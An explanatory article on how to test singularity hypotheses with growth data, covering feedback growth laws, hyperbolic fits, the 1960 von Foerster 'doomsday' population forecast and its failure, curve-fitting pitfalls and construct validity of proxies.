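# Measuring knowledge, technology and interdependence to test singularity hypotheses

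## What the singularity hypothesis predicts about growth

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast, or so different in kind, that past experience is no longer a guide to what follows. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about how accelerating progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity", and in 1965 I. J. Good described a machine that could design machines better than itself. The word has since gained many meanings, most of which can't be tested against numerical data.

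In the version of the singularity hypothesis that can be tested with data, some measure of civilisation grows along a curve that, if it continued, would reach infinity at a finite date. This is a much stronger claim than rapid growth. A quantity that grows exponentially, meaning at a constant percentage rate, eventually passes any given level but never becomes infinite. The hypothesis requires the percentage rate itself to keep rising, and to rise fast enough for the curve to reach infinity at a finite date.

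### Nine meanings of one word

Sandberg's 2010 review, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, sorts the uses of the term into nine lettered types.

| Type | Name | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| A | Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| B | Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of still better technology |
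| C | Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves, in a strong feedback loop |
| D | Superintelligence | Something smarter than humans comes into existence |
| E | Prediction horizon | Fast change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to foresee |
| F | Phase transition | Society shifts to a new form of organisation |
| G | Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both the payoffs and the instability, until a crisis |
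| H | Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is where it starts to slow |
| I | Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some domain goes to infinity in finite time |

The types overlap, and many writers hold several at once. LessWrong's *Singularity*, an index page on a forum that hosts much of this discussion, uses the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's coarser division into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon (Sandberg's type E) and the intelligence explosion. The phrase "singularity hypothesis" also has a different meaning in philosophy. Harris, summarising David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes the singularity as an event in which machines rapidly become significantly smarter than humans, which does not require any quantity to become infinite.

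A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date is type I, and Sandberg thinks few people, if any, find type I plausible as a literal forecast. Those who fit such curves tend to interpret the infinity as a sign of type F or G, a change of regime that the curve cannot describe. Under either interpretation, a large process is already under way and should have left a trace in the historical record, so growth data are relevant evidence.

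Sandberg doubts that the same data can support or refute the intelligence explosion or the prediction horizon. In a toy case from his paper, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises along a straight line, $Y = a + bt$. The machines eventually pass the humans, perhaps with drastic consequences, without any acceleration beforehand. A steady exponential record is therefore little reason to dismiss type C, and a record that bends upwards towards a date is weak evidence for it.

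### The phase-transition conjecture

Type F is mostly a qualitative idea. In December 2020 and February 2021 a LessWrong contributor writing as Valentin2026 tried to make it numerical by borrowing from physics. As an iron magnet approaches its Curie point, the temperature $T_c$ at which it stops being a permanent magnet, its response to an outside magnetic field grows as a power of the remaining distance:

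$$\chi \propto |T - T_c|^{-\gamma}$$

Physicists call $\gamma$ a critical exponent. Other quantities diverge at the same temperature, among them the correlation length, the distance over which two parts of the material still vary together noticeably. Now put time in the place of temperature, and a critical date $t_c$ in the place of the critical temperature. The conjecture is that as $t_c$ approaches, humanity's knowledge, its technology and the interdependence of people who live far apart should each grow as

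$$X = A(t_c - t)^{-\gamma}$$

where $A$ sets the scale. Interdependence plays the part of the correlation length. Technology in this scheme includes quantity as well as novelty, so a second copy of an existing device adds to it.

In a laboratory the experimenter sets the controlling variable, such as temperature, but in history nobody knows what that variable is. Time can stand in for that variable only if it moves towards its critical value at a roughly steady pace. If it stalls before reaching that value, nothing diverges. If it speeds up or slows down on the way, the exponent changes or the curve stops being a power law.

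The analogy also requires a continuous transition, such as the one at the Curie point, because power laws of this kind describe continuous transitions. Ordinary freezing and boiling are abrupt, and the correlation length stays finite through them. Very pure water can even stay liquid below its freezing point until the first crystal forms, and when that happens is partly luck. If a singularity similarly depends on some key invention, extrapolating a smooth curve won't predict its date.

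Calling the singularity a phase transition does not specify what kind of transition it is. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares it to a phase transition in the loose sense of a critical threshold where rapid and fundamental shifts occur. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) uses the term for a switch between modes in a mathematical model of knowledge growth. In that model, the rate of knowledge production can climb to a plateau on one side of a boundary and fall to a finite positive level on the other. The rate stays finite on both sides, so the diverging power law is a further assumption that the term "phase transition" does not imply.

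Nothing on a finite planet becomes infinite, and the physics does not require it to. In a real magnet, correlations cannot extend further than the sample, so an experimenter measures a tall rounded peak where the formula has a spike. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, applied this point to history. They used the example of a coin spinning to rest on a table, which turns faster and faster until friction and air drag stop it abruptly. They estimated a critical date of 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and economic output. They knew that population growth had already peaked, at 2.1 per cent a year in 1970, and interpreted the peak as the start of the rounding. They pointed out that the roughly eighty years between the peak and the critical date are only about 4 per cent of the period their data cover.

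Finite-size effects are legitimate physics, but they make the hypothesis hard to test. If a steepening curve supports the hypothesis and a flattening one is attributed to finite-size effects, no record can count against it. A tester therefore has to fix in advance how close to $t_c$ the flattening may begin, and eighty years is a very wide margin.

The conjecture has had no empirical success so far. In August 2025 its originator applied it to figures from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and reported that a curve with a singularity fitted better than an exponential. A reader found that the comparison was faulty. The originator accepted this in a correction at the head of *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* and wrote that there was "so far no experimental confirmation".

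### Growth laws with and without a date

The physical analogy offers a shape and no mechanism. The usual mechanism is feedback: the more there is of a quantity $X$, the faster more of it appears. In its simplest form,

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = cX^{\varphi}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\varphi$ is the feedback exponent. Dividing both sides by $X$ gives the proportional growth rate, $cX^{\varphi-1}$, and the behaviour turns on whether $\varphi$ exceeds 1.

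At $\varphi = 1$ the growth rate is constant and $X = X_0e^{ct}$, an ordinary exponential. Below 1, the growth rate falls as $X$ gets larger; $X$ still increases without limit, but more slowly than any exponential. Above 1, the growth rate climbs along with $X$. To solve that case, divide the equation by $X^{\varphi}$ and integrate:

$$X^{-(\varphi-1)} = (\varphi-1)\,c\,(t_c - t), \qquad t_c = \frac{1}{(\varphi-1)\,c\,X_0^{\varphi-1}}$$

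with time running from the moment when $X = X_0$. The left side shrinks to zero as $X$ grows without bound, and the right side hits zero at $t = t_c$. Solving for $X$ gives the power law of the conjecture:

$$X = A(t_c - t)^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\varphi - 1}, \qquad A = \left(\frac{\gamma}{c}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Equivalently, $\varphi = 1 + 1/\gamma$. A tester can therefore estimate either $\gamma$ by fitting the curve or $\varphi$ by measuring the feedback, and the two estimates should satisfy this equation.

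When $\varphi = 2$, $\gamma$ is 1 and growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling then takes half the time remaining before $t_c$. A hundred years before $t_c$, the next doubling takes 50 years, the following one 25, and the one after that 12.5. Infinitely many doublings fit within the century.

Any exponent above 1 produces a date, even one only slightly above. Suppose that four quantities all start at 1, growing at 1 per cent a year:

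| Growth law | Year 50 | Year 90 | Year 99 | Year 500 | Critical date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential ($\varphi = 1$) | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 148 | none |
| Weak feedback ($\varphi = 1.1$) | 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1,024 | year 1000 |
| Double exponential | 1.9 | 4.3 | 5.4 | about $10^{64}$ | none |
| Hyperbolic ($\varphi = 2$) | 2 | 10 | 100 | (past its date) | year 100 |

The curve with $\varphi = 1.1$ is almost indistinguishable from an exponential for most of a century, but unlike the exponential, it has a singularity. The double exponential is astronomically larger by year 500 and its growth rate always rises, but it never reaches infinity. Acceleration alone is therefore not evidence for the hypothesis.

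The double exponential matters because Ray Kurzweil, probably the best-known advocate of the singularity, adopted it. In Sandberg's reconstruction, knowledge $W$ drives the speed of technology and technology drives the growth of knowledge, which gives an ordinary exponential. Kurzweil then multiplied the growth rate by computing resources that grow exponentially regardless of $W$, so that $dW/dt = ke^{bt}W$ and $\log W$ grows exponentially. Sandberg asks why computing resources should grow on a fixed schedule when knowledge helps to produce them. If knowledge feeds back into them at all, the model again predicts infinite knowledge at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts that Kurzweil found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

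A small change to an equation can turn one kind of growth into the other. The equation $dX/dt = X(1 + \log X)$ gives a double exponential. Squaring the logarithm changes the solution to $X = e^{\tan t}$, which reaches infinity at a finite date but is not a power law. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "singular growth" for every curve that reaches infinity in finite time, whether or not it is hyperbolic. Rejecting the power law for a data set therefore rules out the most natural form of singular growth, but not necessarily the others.

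Growth can also speed up in steps. Robin Hanson, an economist, fitted three exponential modes to estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in the farming mode and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. Sandberg reports that a hyperbola fitted the same data less well. Each of Hanson's modes is an ordinary exponential, so such a record looks like long-run acceleration but contains no $t_c$.

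Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, economists whose argument Sandberg reports, would rule out a singularity at a finite date before looking at any data. They required that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and never have started from zero at a finite date in the past. Only $\varphi = 1$ meets both conditions. Sandberg replies that a simple growth equation need not hold for all time, which seems right. Newtonian gravity also contains infinities, and engineers use it where it works. The researchers behind the software-growth model discussed in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) likewise treat its infinity as the point where the model breaks down.

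### People and science

A feedback exponent above 1 can look like something put in by hand. It can also emerge from two quantities that feed each other, neither of them explosive alone. The conjecture's second instalment used people $N$ and science $S$. Population grows in proportion to its own size and to the level of science. Science grows in proportion to its own level and to the number of researchers, which is itself proportional to population:

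$$\frac{dN}{dt} = C_1NS, \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = C_2NS$$

Hold science fixed and population grows exponentially. Hold population fixed and science does the same. To see what they do together, divide one equation by the other, which gives $dN/dS = C_1/C_2$, and integrate:

$$N = \frac{C_1}{C_2}S$$

An added constant, set by the starting values, ceases to matter once both quantities are large. Putting this back into the equation for science gives $dS/dt = C_1S^2$, which is the hyperbolic case:

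$$S = \frac{1}{C_1(t_c - t)}, \qquad N = \frac{1}{C_2(t_c - t)}$$

Population and science grow in proportion to each other, and both have $\gamma = 1$. Hyperbolic growth does not require discoveries to build on earlier ones. If science advances in proportion to population alone, so that $dS/dt = C_2N$, the same steps give $N = (C_1/2C_2)S^2$ and $dS/dt = (C_1/2)S^2$. Science still grows hyperbolically, and population diverges on the same date as science, with $\gamma = 2$.

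The conjecture's own pair of equations is close to a model that economists know from Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Kremer took output to be $Y = Ap^{\alpha}$, with $A$ for technology, $p$ for population, $\alpha$ below 1 and the amount of land fixed. Income per person is then $Ap^{\alpha-1}$. He made the Malthusian assumption that people multiply whenever income exceeds some level $\bar{y}$ and dwindle when it falls short, so population settles at the size that technology can support, $p = (A/\bar{y})^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. He also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology therefore grows at the rate $gp$, where $g$ is research productivity per head. Taking logarithms of the population equation and differentiating,

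$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

The population growth rate is proportional to population, so $\varphi = 2$. Kremer also tried a weaker assumption, under which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage. The growth rate is then proportional to $p^{\alpha}$, or roughly $p^{2/3}$ on his figures, which makes $\varphi$ about 5/3 and $\gamma$ about 1.5. This changes the exponent, but the model still predicts a singularity at a finite date.

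Kremer checked the simple version of the model against population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Across 37 intervals, each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, and the intercept was indistinguishable from zero, as the model requires. Taken at face value, and starting from the 1960 population of three billion, that slope implies a $t_c$ around 2023, close to the date of November 2026 that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published in 1960. The oldest population figures are based on archaeology and guesswork, though Kremer argued that random errors in them would bias the test against his result.

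World population did not follow the curve to its end, and Kremer's fuller model offers a reason. Population can only grow so fast. Once technology grows faster than that, income per person starts to rise, and at high incomes people have fewer children. This breaks the loop in which more people produce more ideas and those ideas lead to more people. Valentin2026 therefore proposes keeping the equations but letting $N$ stand for everything that produces science, including computers. That may be right, but it replaces population, which censuses count, with a quantity that nobody has yet defined.

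Coupled growth adds a prediction that a single curve lacks. Johansen and Sornette found that in a model where technology and capital feed each other, they can both diverge at the same date, with different exponents, even when technology's feedback on itself is too weak to produce a singularity on its own. If knowledge, technology and interdependence belong to one such system, their curves may differ, but separate fits should give the same $t_c$.

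### Proxies, stocks and flows

Nobody can count knowledge directly, so anyone testing a singularity hypothesis has to pick a proxy, a countable quantity used in its place. Population was a tolerable proxy for the world's research capacity while people did all the thinking. Published papers, lines of code, stored data and computing power are candidates for the present, but each can grow for reasons unrelated to what it is supposed to measure.

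Many proxies come in two forms. A stock is the total accumulated so far, such as all the papers ever published. A flow is the amount added per year, such as the papers published in 2025. Under exponential growth the choice hardly matters, since the stock and its flow grow at the same percentage rate. Near a critical date it does. Differentiate a stock that follows the power law and the flow is

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \gamma A(t_c - t)^{-(\gamma+1)}$$

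Yearly output has the same singularity date as the stock, but its exponent $\gamma$ is larger by one. If the stock of papers grows hyperbolically with $\gamma = 1$ and $\varphi = 2$, yearly output has $\gamma = 2$, and fitting the feedback equation to that output gives $\varphi = 1.5$. Two researchers could therefore correctly report different exponents for the same history if one measured the stock and the other measured yearly output.

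In one case, whether there is an infinity at all depends on the choice between stock and flow. Johansen and Sornette give an example in which the growth rate diverges as $(t_c - t)^{-1/2}$. The area under that curve is finite, so the stock rises ever more steeply but is still finite at the critical date, while the flow goes to infinity.

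## How to fit a curve that ends at a date

An exponential and a power law towards a date can look alike for decades when drawn as totals, but their growth rates behave differently from the start. Take the logarithm of $X = A(t_c - t)^{-\gamma}$ and differentiate, and the proportional growth rate $g$ is

$$g = \frac{\gamma}{t_c - t}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{g} = \frac{t_c - t}{\gamma}$$

The quantity $1/g$ is a time, which is 50 years when growth is 2 per cent a year. When $1/g$ is plotted against the date, a power law gives a straight line with slope $-1/\gamma$ that reaches zero at $t_c$. If $\gamma = 1$, the height of the line is the number of years left until $t_c$. An exponential gives a flat line, and a double exponential gives a curve that falls towards zero ever more slowly without reaching it. If the growth rate is falling, the line rises.

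### The procedure

1. Compute growth rates. For readings $X_1$ and $X_2$ at times $t_1$ and $t_2$, $g = \ln(X_2/X_1)/(t_2 - t_1)$, which belongs to the middle of the interval. Choose intervals long enough for growth to stand out from measurement error. If each reading has a 5 per cent error, a growth rate computed over one year is uncertain by about 7 percentage points, and one computed over twenty years by about 0.35.
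2. Plot $1/g$ against time. Use the plot for diagnosis and leave the estimate to the next step, because noise can push a growth rate close to zero and send $1/g$ off the page.
3. Fit both curves to the logarithm of $X$ by least squares, the method that minimises the sum of squared errors. On a logarithmic scale a 5 per cent error counts the same in every year. The exponential has two constants and the power law has three. For any one trial value of $t_c$, the power law is a straight line in $\ln(t_c - t)$, so a program can step through trial dates and refit the other two constants each time.
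4. Run a holdout test: fit both curves to the earlier data only, then judge them on the later data. Judge growth rates as well as totals.
5. Report an interval for $t_c$. Keep every trial date at which the fit is not significantly worse than the best one. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with known size $\sigma$, the 95 per cent interval contains each date at which the sum of squared errors, divided by $\sigma^2$, is within 3.84 of its minimum. The interval is usually lopsided, and often it has no upper end.

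### A synthetic case

Suppose a quantity follows a perfect hyperbola with $t_c = 2050$ and equals 100 in the year 2000. By 2020 it has grown by a factor of 50/30, or 1.67. An exponential that matches it in both years grows at about 2.6 per cent a year.

| Year | Hyperbola | Matched exponential | Hyperbola relative to exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2010 | 125 | 129 | −3% |
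| 2020 | 167 | 167 | 0 |
| 2025 | 200 | 189 | +6% |
| 2030 | 250 | 215 | +16% |
| 2040 | 500 | 278 | +80% |

Over the twenty years of data, the hyperbola and the best-fitting exponential are never more than about 3 per cent apart, so a measurement error of 5 per cent hides the difference. Even with twenty-one yearly readings whose errors are independent, the bend that distinguishes the two curves is only about as large as its standard error. It would take about a hundred independent readings over the same twenty years to make the bend twice its standard error.

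The hyperbola grows at an average of 2.2 per cent a year in the first decade and 2.9 per cent in the second. This acceleration of about 0.65 percentage points is smaller than the uncertainty in measuring it, which is about 1.2 points if the readings for 2000, 2010 and 2020 have 5 per cent errors.

A holdout test within the same twenty years also fails. An exponential through the values for 2000 and 2010 reaches 156 in 2020, about 6 per cent below the true 167, but the errors in ten years of yearly readings make that forecast uncertain by roughly 7 per cent. Another ten years of data would help far more, because by 2030 the gap is three times the measurement error.

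A tester can work out in advance whether a series has any chance of separating the two curves. Let $T_1$ be the time remaining until the supposed critical date when the data begin, and $T_2$ the time remaining when they end. An exponential that matches a hyperbola at both ends exceeds it halfway through by a factor of

$$\frac{T_1 + T_2}{2\sqrt{T_1T_2}}$$

With 50 and 30 years this comes to 1.033. If the result is no larger than the measurement error, the data cover too short a period to answer the question, even if they are reported to many decimal places.

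#### Why a high R² proves little

People who fit curves often report $R^2$, the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. In a growing series, most of the variation is the rise itself, which any smoothly rising curve captures. An exponential fitted to the hyperbola above, with no noise added, has an $R^2$ of about 0.995 on the logarithmic scale even though it is the wrong curve. With 5 per cent noise, the right and wrong curves both have an $R^2$ of about 0.90, differing by about 0.004. A slightly higher $R^2$ for the power law is no evidence for it, because the power law contains the exponential as a limiting case and so can never fit worse on the data used for fitting.

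#### Why the date runs to the edge of the search range

A power law approaches an exponential as $t_c$ moves further into the future, if $\gamma$ rises in proportion so that $\gamma/(t_c - t)$ stays at the observed growth rate. This explains a common failure. If the true series is exponential, random errors bend it slightly downwards about half the time. The best $t_c$ is then infinite, and the program stops at the latest date that its user allowed. A result of 2100 from a search between 2027 and 2100 is therefore not evidence for a singularity in that year.

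A fitted date at the near edge, immediately after the last reading, can also be misleading. The program may have put the spike there to fit a jump in the last one or two readings, perhaps caused by a database widening its coverage. Series that grow along a straight line have no date to find, because their percentage growth falls every year. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, an essay that fits hyperbolas to several series about AI, reports that benchmark scores, tokens per dollar and intervals between model releases were all linear, with no pole.

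With $\gamma$ left free, the interval of one standard error either side of the best estimate for the synthetic series runs from about 2030 to no singularity at all. Fixing $\gamma$ at 1 shrinks the standard error of $t_c$ to less than three years, but this precision comes entirely from the assumption. In a hyperbola $1/g$ is the time remaining, so the fit converts any growth rate into a date. A hyperbola fitted to twenty years of *exponential* growth at 2.6 per cent, ending in 2020, again gives a date of about 2050, with the same small error. Anyone who fixes $\gamma$ should therefore also show the result with $\gamma$ free.

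### The forecast of 1960

The best-known application of this method is a forecast of world population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued in *Doomsday* that the usual theory of animal populations, in which crowding slows growth, does not fit people, because people communicate. People who communicate can form coalitions, and the members of a large enough coalition play a game against nature instead of against one another. More people could then mean faster growth per head. The paper wrote the growth rate per head as $a_0N^{1/k}$, where $N$ is population, so $\gamma = k$ and $\varphi = 1 + 1/k$ in the notation used here.

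To test this they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded figures that they suspected of merely copying one another. Least squares gave

$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

with errors of ±5.50 years on the date, ±0.14 × 10¹¹ on the scale and ±0.009 on the exponent. The estimates scattered around the curve by about 7 per cent. Unlike many later users of hyperbolas, von Foerster and colleagues left the exponent free, and it came out close to 1 anyway.

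This was a much better data set than the synthetic one. The remaining time fell from 2,027 years at the start to 69 at the end. The midpoint formula gives 2.8, so an exponential that matched the curve at both ends would have been nearly three times too high around the year 979. A 7 per cent scatter could not hide a gap that large, so the fit did establish that world population had grown faster than exponentially over two millennia. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* goes further, treating the equation as a striking discovery and calling its description of the years 1 to 1958 extremely accurate. But a close fit over that period is little evidence of whether the law would hold for another 69 years.

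The paper defends the extrapolation on the grounds that it went only 4 per cent beyond the last observation. That is right in calendar years, but it is a strange way to measure growth, because the curve doubles infinitely many times within that 4 per cent. (The paper gives each doubling time as 0.445 of the time remaining, but its own formula yields 0.503.) The paper also calculates that Charlemagne, using the same equation and the population evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It scores these imaginary forecasts against its own estimate of 2026.87, which nobody had observed, so the exercise is not a holdout test, though it resembles one.

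The fitted constant falls in mid-November 2026, but two decimals of a year are too coarse to identify Friday 13 November, and the error is 5.5 years. If ±5.50 means one standard error, a 95 per cent interval would run from about 2016 to 2038. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the day a joke because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

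### How the record left the curve

The curve predicts that population grows at a rate of $0.99/(2026.87 - t)$ in year $t$. That is about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 2.7 per cent in 1990 and 14 per cent in 2020.

Rounded world totals are enough to check it. Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) gives half a billion people in 1650, 1.13 billion in 1850, 2.5 billion in 1950 and 5.8 billion in 1997. A booklet on population limits from Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021), a religious environmental group, gives three billion in 1960, four in 1974, five in 1987 and seven in 2011. The growth rates and $1/g$ values below are calculated from these totals.

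| Interval | Growth per year, record | Growth per year, curve | 1/g, record | 1/g, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1850 | 0.41% | 0.37% | 245 years | 267 years |
| 1850–1950 | 0.79% | 0.82% | 126 years | 121 years |
| 1960–1974 | 2.1% | 1.7% | 49 years | 60 years |
| 1974–1987 | 1.7% | 2.1% | 58 years | 47 years |
| 1987–2011 | 1.4% | 3.8% | 71 years | 26 years |

For three centuries the record stays close to the curve. Between 1960 and 1974 growth is faster than the curve predicts, so $1/g$ lies below the predicted line. $1/g$ then rises instead of falling towards zero, and the actual growth rate drops below the predicted rate around 1973. The gap later widens. Moffett (1994) reported that at the growth rates of the time the population of 5.6 billion would double by 2035, which implies growth of 1.7 per cent a year, when the curve predicted 3.0 per cent. From 2011 to 2021 the population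 grew at about 1 per cent a year, while the curve predicted 14 per cent by 2020.

The plot also shows how loosely two points determine a date. A straight line through only the first two rows, each plotted at the middle of its interval, reaches zero in about 2058. That is three decades after the published date, even though both rows agree with the published curve to within about 10 per cent.

Totals took much longer to show the change. The next table sets the record beside the 1960 curve and beside a plain exponential, which starts from the actual population of 1960 and continues at the average rate of the previous thirty years, 1.35 per cent. (Population was two billion in 1930, according to the same booklet.)

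| Year | Record (billions) | 1960 curve | Exponential | Record relative to 1960 curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | +7% |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 | +14% |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 | +7% |
| 1997 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 4.9 | −6% |
| 2011 | 7.0 | 11.6 | 6.0 | −40% |

While population grew faster than the curve, it rose above it, and in 1974 it was about 14 per cent higher. The gap began to shrink once population's growth rate fell below the curve's, but it took about twenty years to close because a total includes all past growth. According to Moffett, total numbers kept climbing after the growth rate had fallen from its peak because poorer countries had so many young people.

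Accounts differ slightly on when population lost its lead over the curve. The Greek news site iefimerida's *Τελειώνει ο κόσμος στις 13 Νοεμβρίου 2026;* (2026) reports the historian Alan MacEachern's date of around 1993. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the abstract of a 2010 talk, says population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its doomsday. With the published constants, the curve gives 5.64 billion at the start of 1994, compared with Moffett's rounded 5.6 billion. The two accounts describe the same crossing, and a rounding error of 1 per cent is enough to change whether 1994 falls before or after it.

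The result of the holdout test can depend on whether it compares totals or growth rates. Someone who fitted both curves in 1960 and judged them on the total for 1987 would have preferred the hyperbola. They would have preferred it in 1997 too, thirty-seven years after the fit, when the hyperbola was 7 per cent too high and the exponential 15 per cent too low. Only the last row of the table favours the exponential. Someone who judged the curves on growth rates would have seen the problem with the hyperbola in the 1970s or, allowing for the time it takes to compile reliable totals, in the early 1980s.

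### Critics and later checks

The paper drew replies at once. *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961), a set of letters that includes a response from von Foerster and his co-authors, filled eleven pages of *Science* in March 1961. In June the demographer Ansley Coale continued the argument in a letter, *Population Density and Growth*, and they answered him too. Demographers of the time projected population from fertility and mortality. The three authors, who worked in electrical engineering, also wanted to account for people's ability to communicate and so enlarge their resources, and they were willing to use one equation in place of the details.

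According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), critics objected that the model took too little account of practical limits on human population growth. The highest birth rates recorded for whole countries are around 50 per thousand people a year, so even if nobody died, growth could hardly exceed 5 per cent a year. The curve's growth rate passes 5 per cent in 2007. It was therefore certain in 1960 that population would leave the curve by 2007, two decades before its critical date. A tester can apply the same check to any proxy by finding the fastest growth that is physically possible and working out when the fitted curve's growth rate exceeds it.

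That objection defeats the literal forecast, but the curve could still work for a time before then, and it did rather well. IBTimes UK credits the equation with coming closer than many demographic projections in the 1970s and 1980s. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the checks that appeared in *Science* in those years. The mathematician James Serrin asked in July 1975, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and Umpleby's own note of September 1987 was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The 1987 title was correct about totals, since the world had about 7 per cent more people than the curve predicted. But population was by then growing at less than 2 per cent a year, compared with 2.5 per cent on the curve, so its lead was shrinking.

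Fowler (1983, *Binary Population Growth Processes*) also held that the yearly increase in population depends on the square of the population, which makes growth hyperbolic. The percentage growth rate should then have kept rising with population. But the average population was more than a quarter larger in 1974–1987 than in 1960–1974, and the growth rate was lower.

Refitting with newer data changes the result, as expected if the law no longer holds. Smith and Moore, in a classroom exercise, have students estimate the exponent and the doomsday date, and warn them that better and later data give no reason to expect the doomsday date published in 1960. Willms added the figures from 1960 onwards and found that they no longer supported the model. He proposed S-shaped replacements that level off at a carrying capacity, the largest population the planet can sustain. Their five free constants let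 them follow the slowdown in growth that the original model failed to fit, but because they were chosen after that slowdown, they need their own holdout test before anyone relies on their ceilings.

### The date passes

On 13 November 2026 the world had a little over eight billion people. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, objected in advance to treating this as a refutation of the forecast, because the original paper was partly tongue in cheek. He has a good case, since the original paper's subtitle made the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years, and its last section called for a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to keep the birth rate equal to the death rate. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in the infinity and was using it to get attention. The paper estimated that the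 birth rate would need to fall to about half its 1960 level, and IBTimes UK puts today's global rate at slightly less than half.

The passing of the date did not settle much, because the stated error on $t_c$ extends to the middle of 2032. But a $t_c$ in 2032 would not fit the data either, since it implies growth of about 8 per cent in 2020 and a population above 30 billion in November 2026. Growth rates were evidence against continued hyperbolic growth long before the date arrived.

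The failure's implications for a wider singularity hypothesis depend on what population was meant to represent. Population is useful as a proxy for research capacity because estimates of it go back thousands of years, but it also depends on family size, which has no fixed relation to how much a society knows. When families became smaller in the 1970s, the growth of knowledge might have slowed too, or it might have stopped being connected to population. Population figures cannot show which happened. Anyone who wants to use the second explanation has to specify beforehand which events would disqualify population as a proxy.

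### Could the date still be roughly right for technology?

In December 2020, Valentin2026, the LessWrong contributor behind the phase-transition conjecture, proposed a more ambitious version of the second explanation. In this example, a researcher in 1960 uses population as a measure of the world's computing power and predicts a singularity in 2026, 66 years ahead. Population then leaves the curve, but computers spread and take over some of the computing. At the time of the post, forecasts of a technological singularity ranged from about 2030 to 2100, or 70 to 140 years after 1960. The 66-year prediction would therefore be almost exact at best and too short by a factor of slightly more than two at worst. Valentin2026 concluded that a chosen measure will probably stop following its power law before the singularity, but that the predicted wait may still be of the right order of magnitude.

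The first lesson agrees with everything in the population record, but no observations support the second because nobody has seen a technological singularity. The figure of 70 to 140 years is a range of other people's forecasts, and agreement between one forecast and several others does not show that any of them is right. Von Foerster and his co-authors made a similar mistake when they judged Charlemagne's hypothetical forecast against their own estimate.

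The standard is also very lenient. If an answer passes when it is within a factor of two of some date in the range, a researcher in 1960 could have named any year from 1995 to 2240 and passed. A guess of "about a lifetime from now", with no equation behind it, does as well as the fitted curve. The ratio also depends on the starting date. If the singularity came in 2100, the forecast would be wrong by a factor of 2.1 counted from 1960. Counted from the end of 2020, when the argument appeared, it would be wrong by a factor of 13, since the forecast wait was six years and the actual wait would be about eighty.

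Data could test one version of the argument, in which people and computers together kept to the 1960 curve after people alone had left it. In 2011 the curve stood at 11.6 billion and the population at 7 billion, so the world's computers would have had to do the work of about 4.6 billion people. By 2020 the curve had reached 26.6 billion, and computers would have had to do the work of about 19 billion people, roughly four times as many. Valentin2026 suggested letting the fit determine how many computers equal one person. A conversion rate can always be chosen to match the curve in one year, so the test is whether the same rate also matches it in the other years.

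## What makes a count a valid measure

Adding computers to people at a fixed conversion rate requires a claim about how a count relates to a quantity that nobody can observe. Every proxy in a singularity test depends on such a claim, though few testers write it down. Psychologists met this problem early because they can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly. They use the term *construct validity* for the extent to which a test measures what its users take it to measure.

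### Construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic treatment of this idea. An examiner can check a multiple-choice spelling test against dictation, but no such standard exists for anxiety. In the paper's example, a test has a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test could be measuring either anxiety or academic ambition. It also correlates with an existing anxiety scale (0.68) and with fraternity brothers' ratings of who is tense (0.45), but has almost no relation to social class or career aims. Ambition should be related to both of those, so it is unlikely to be what the test measures.

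Cronbach and Meehl held that a hidden quantity gets its meaning from its "nomological network", the laws that connect it to other things. The singularity hypothesis has only a few such laws for knowledge. For instance, more knowledge should lead to more technology, and the amount of knowledge should not jump because a publisher has added journals to a database. A count of papers is a good proxy for knowledge to the extent that its changes match those the laws predict.

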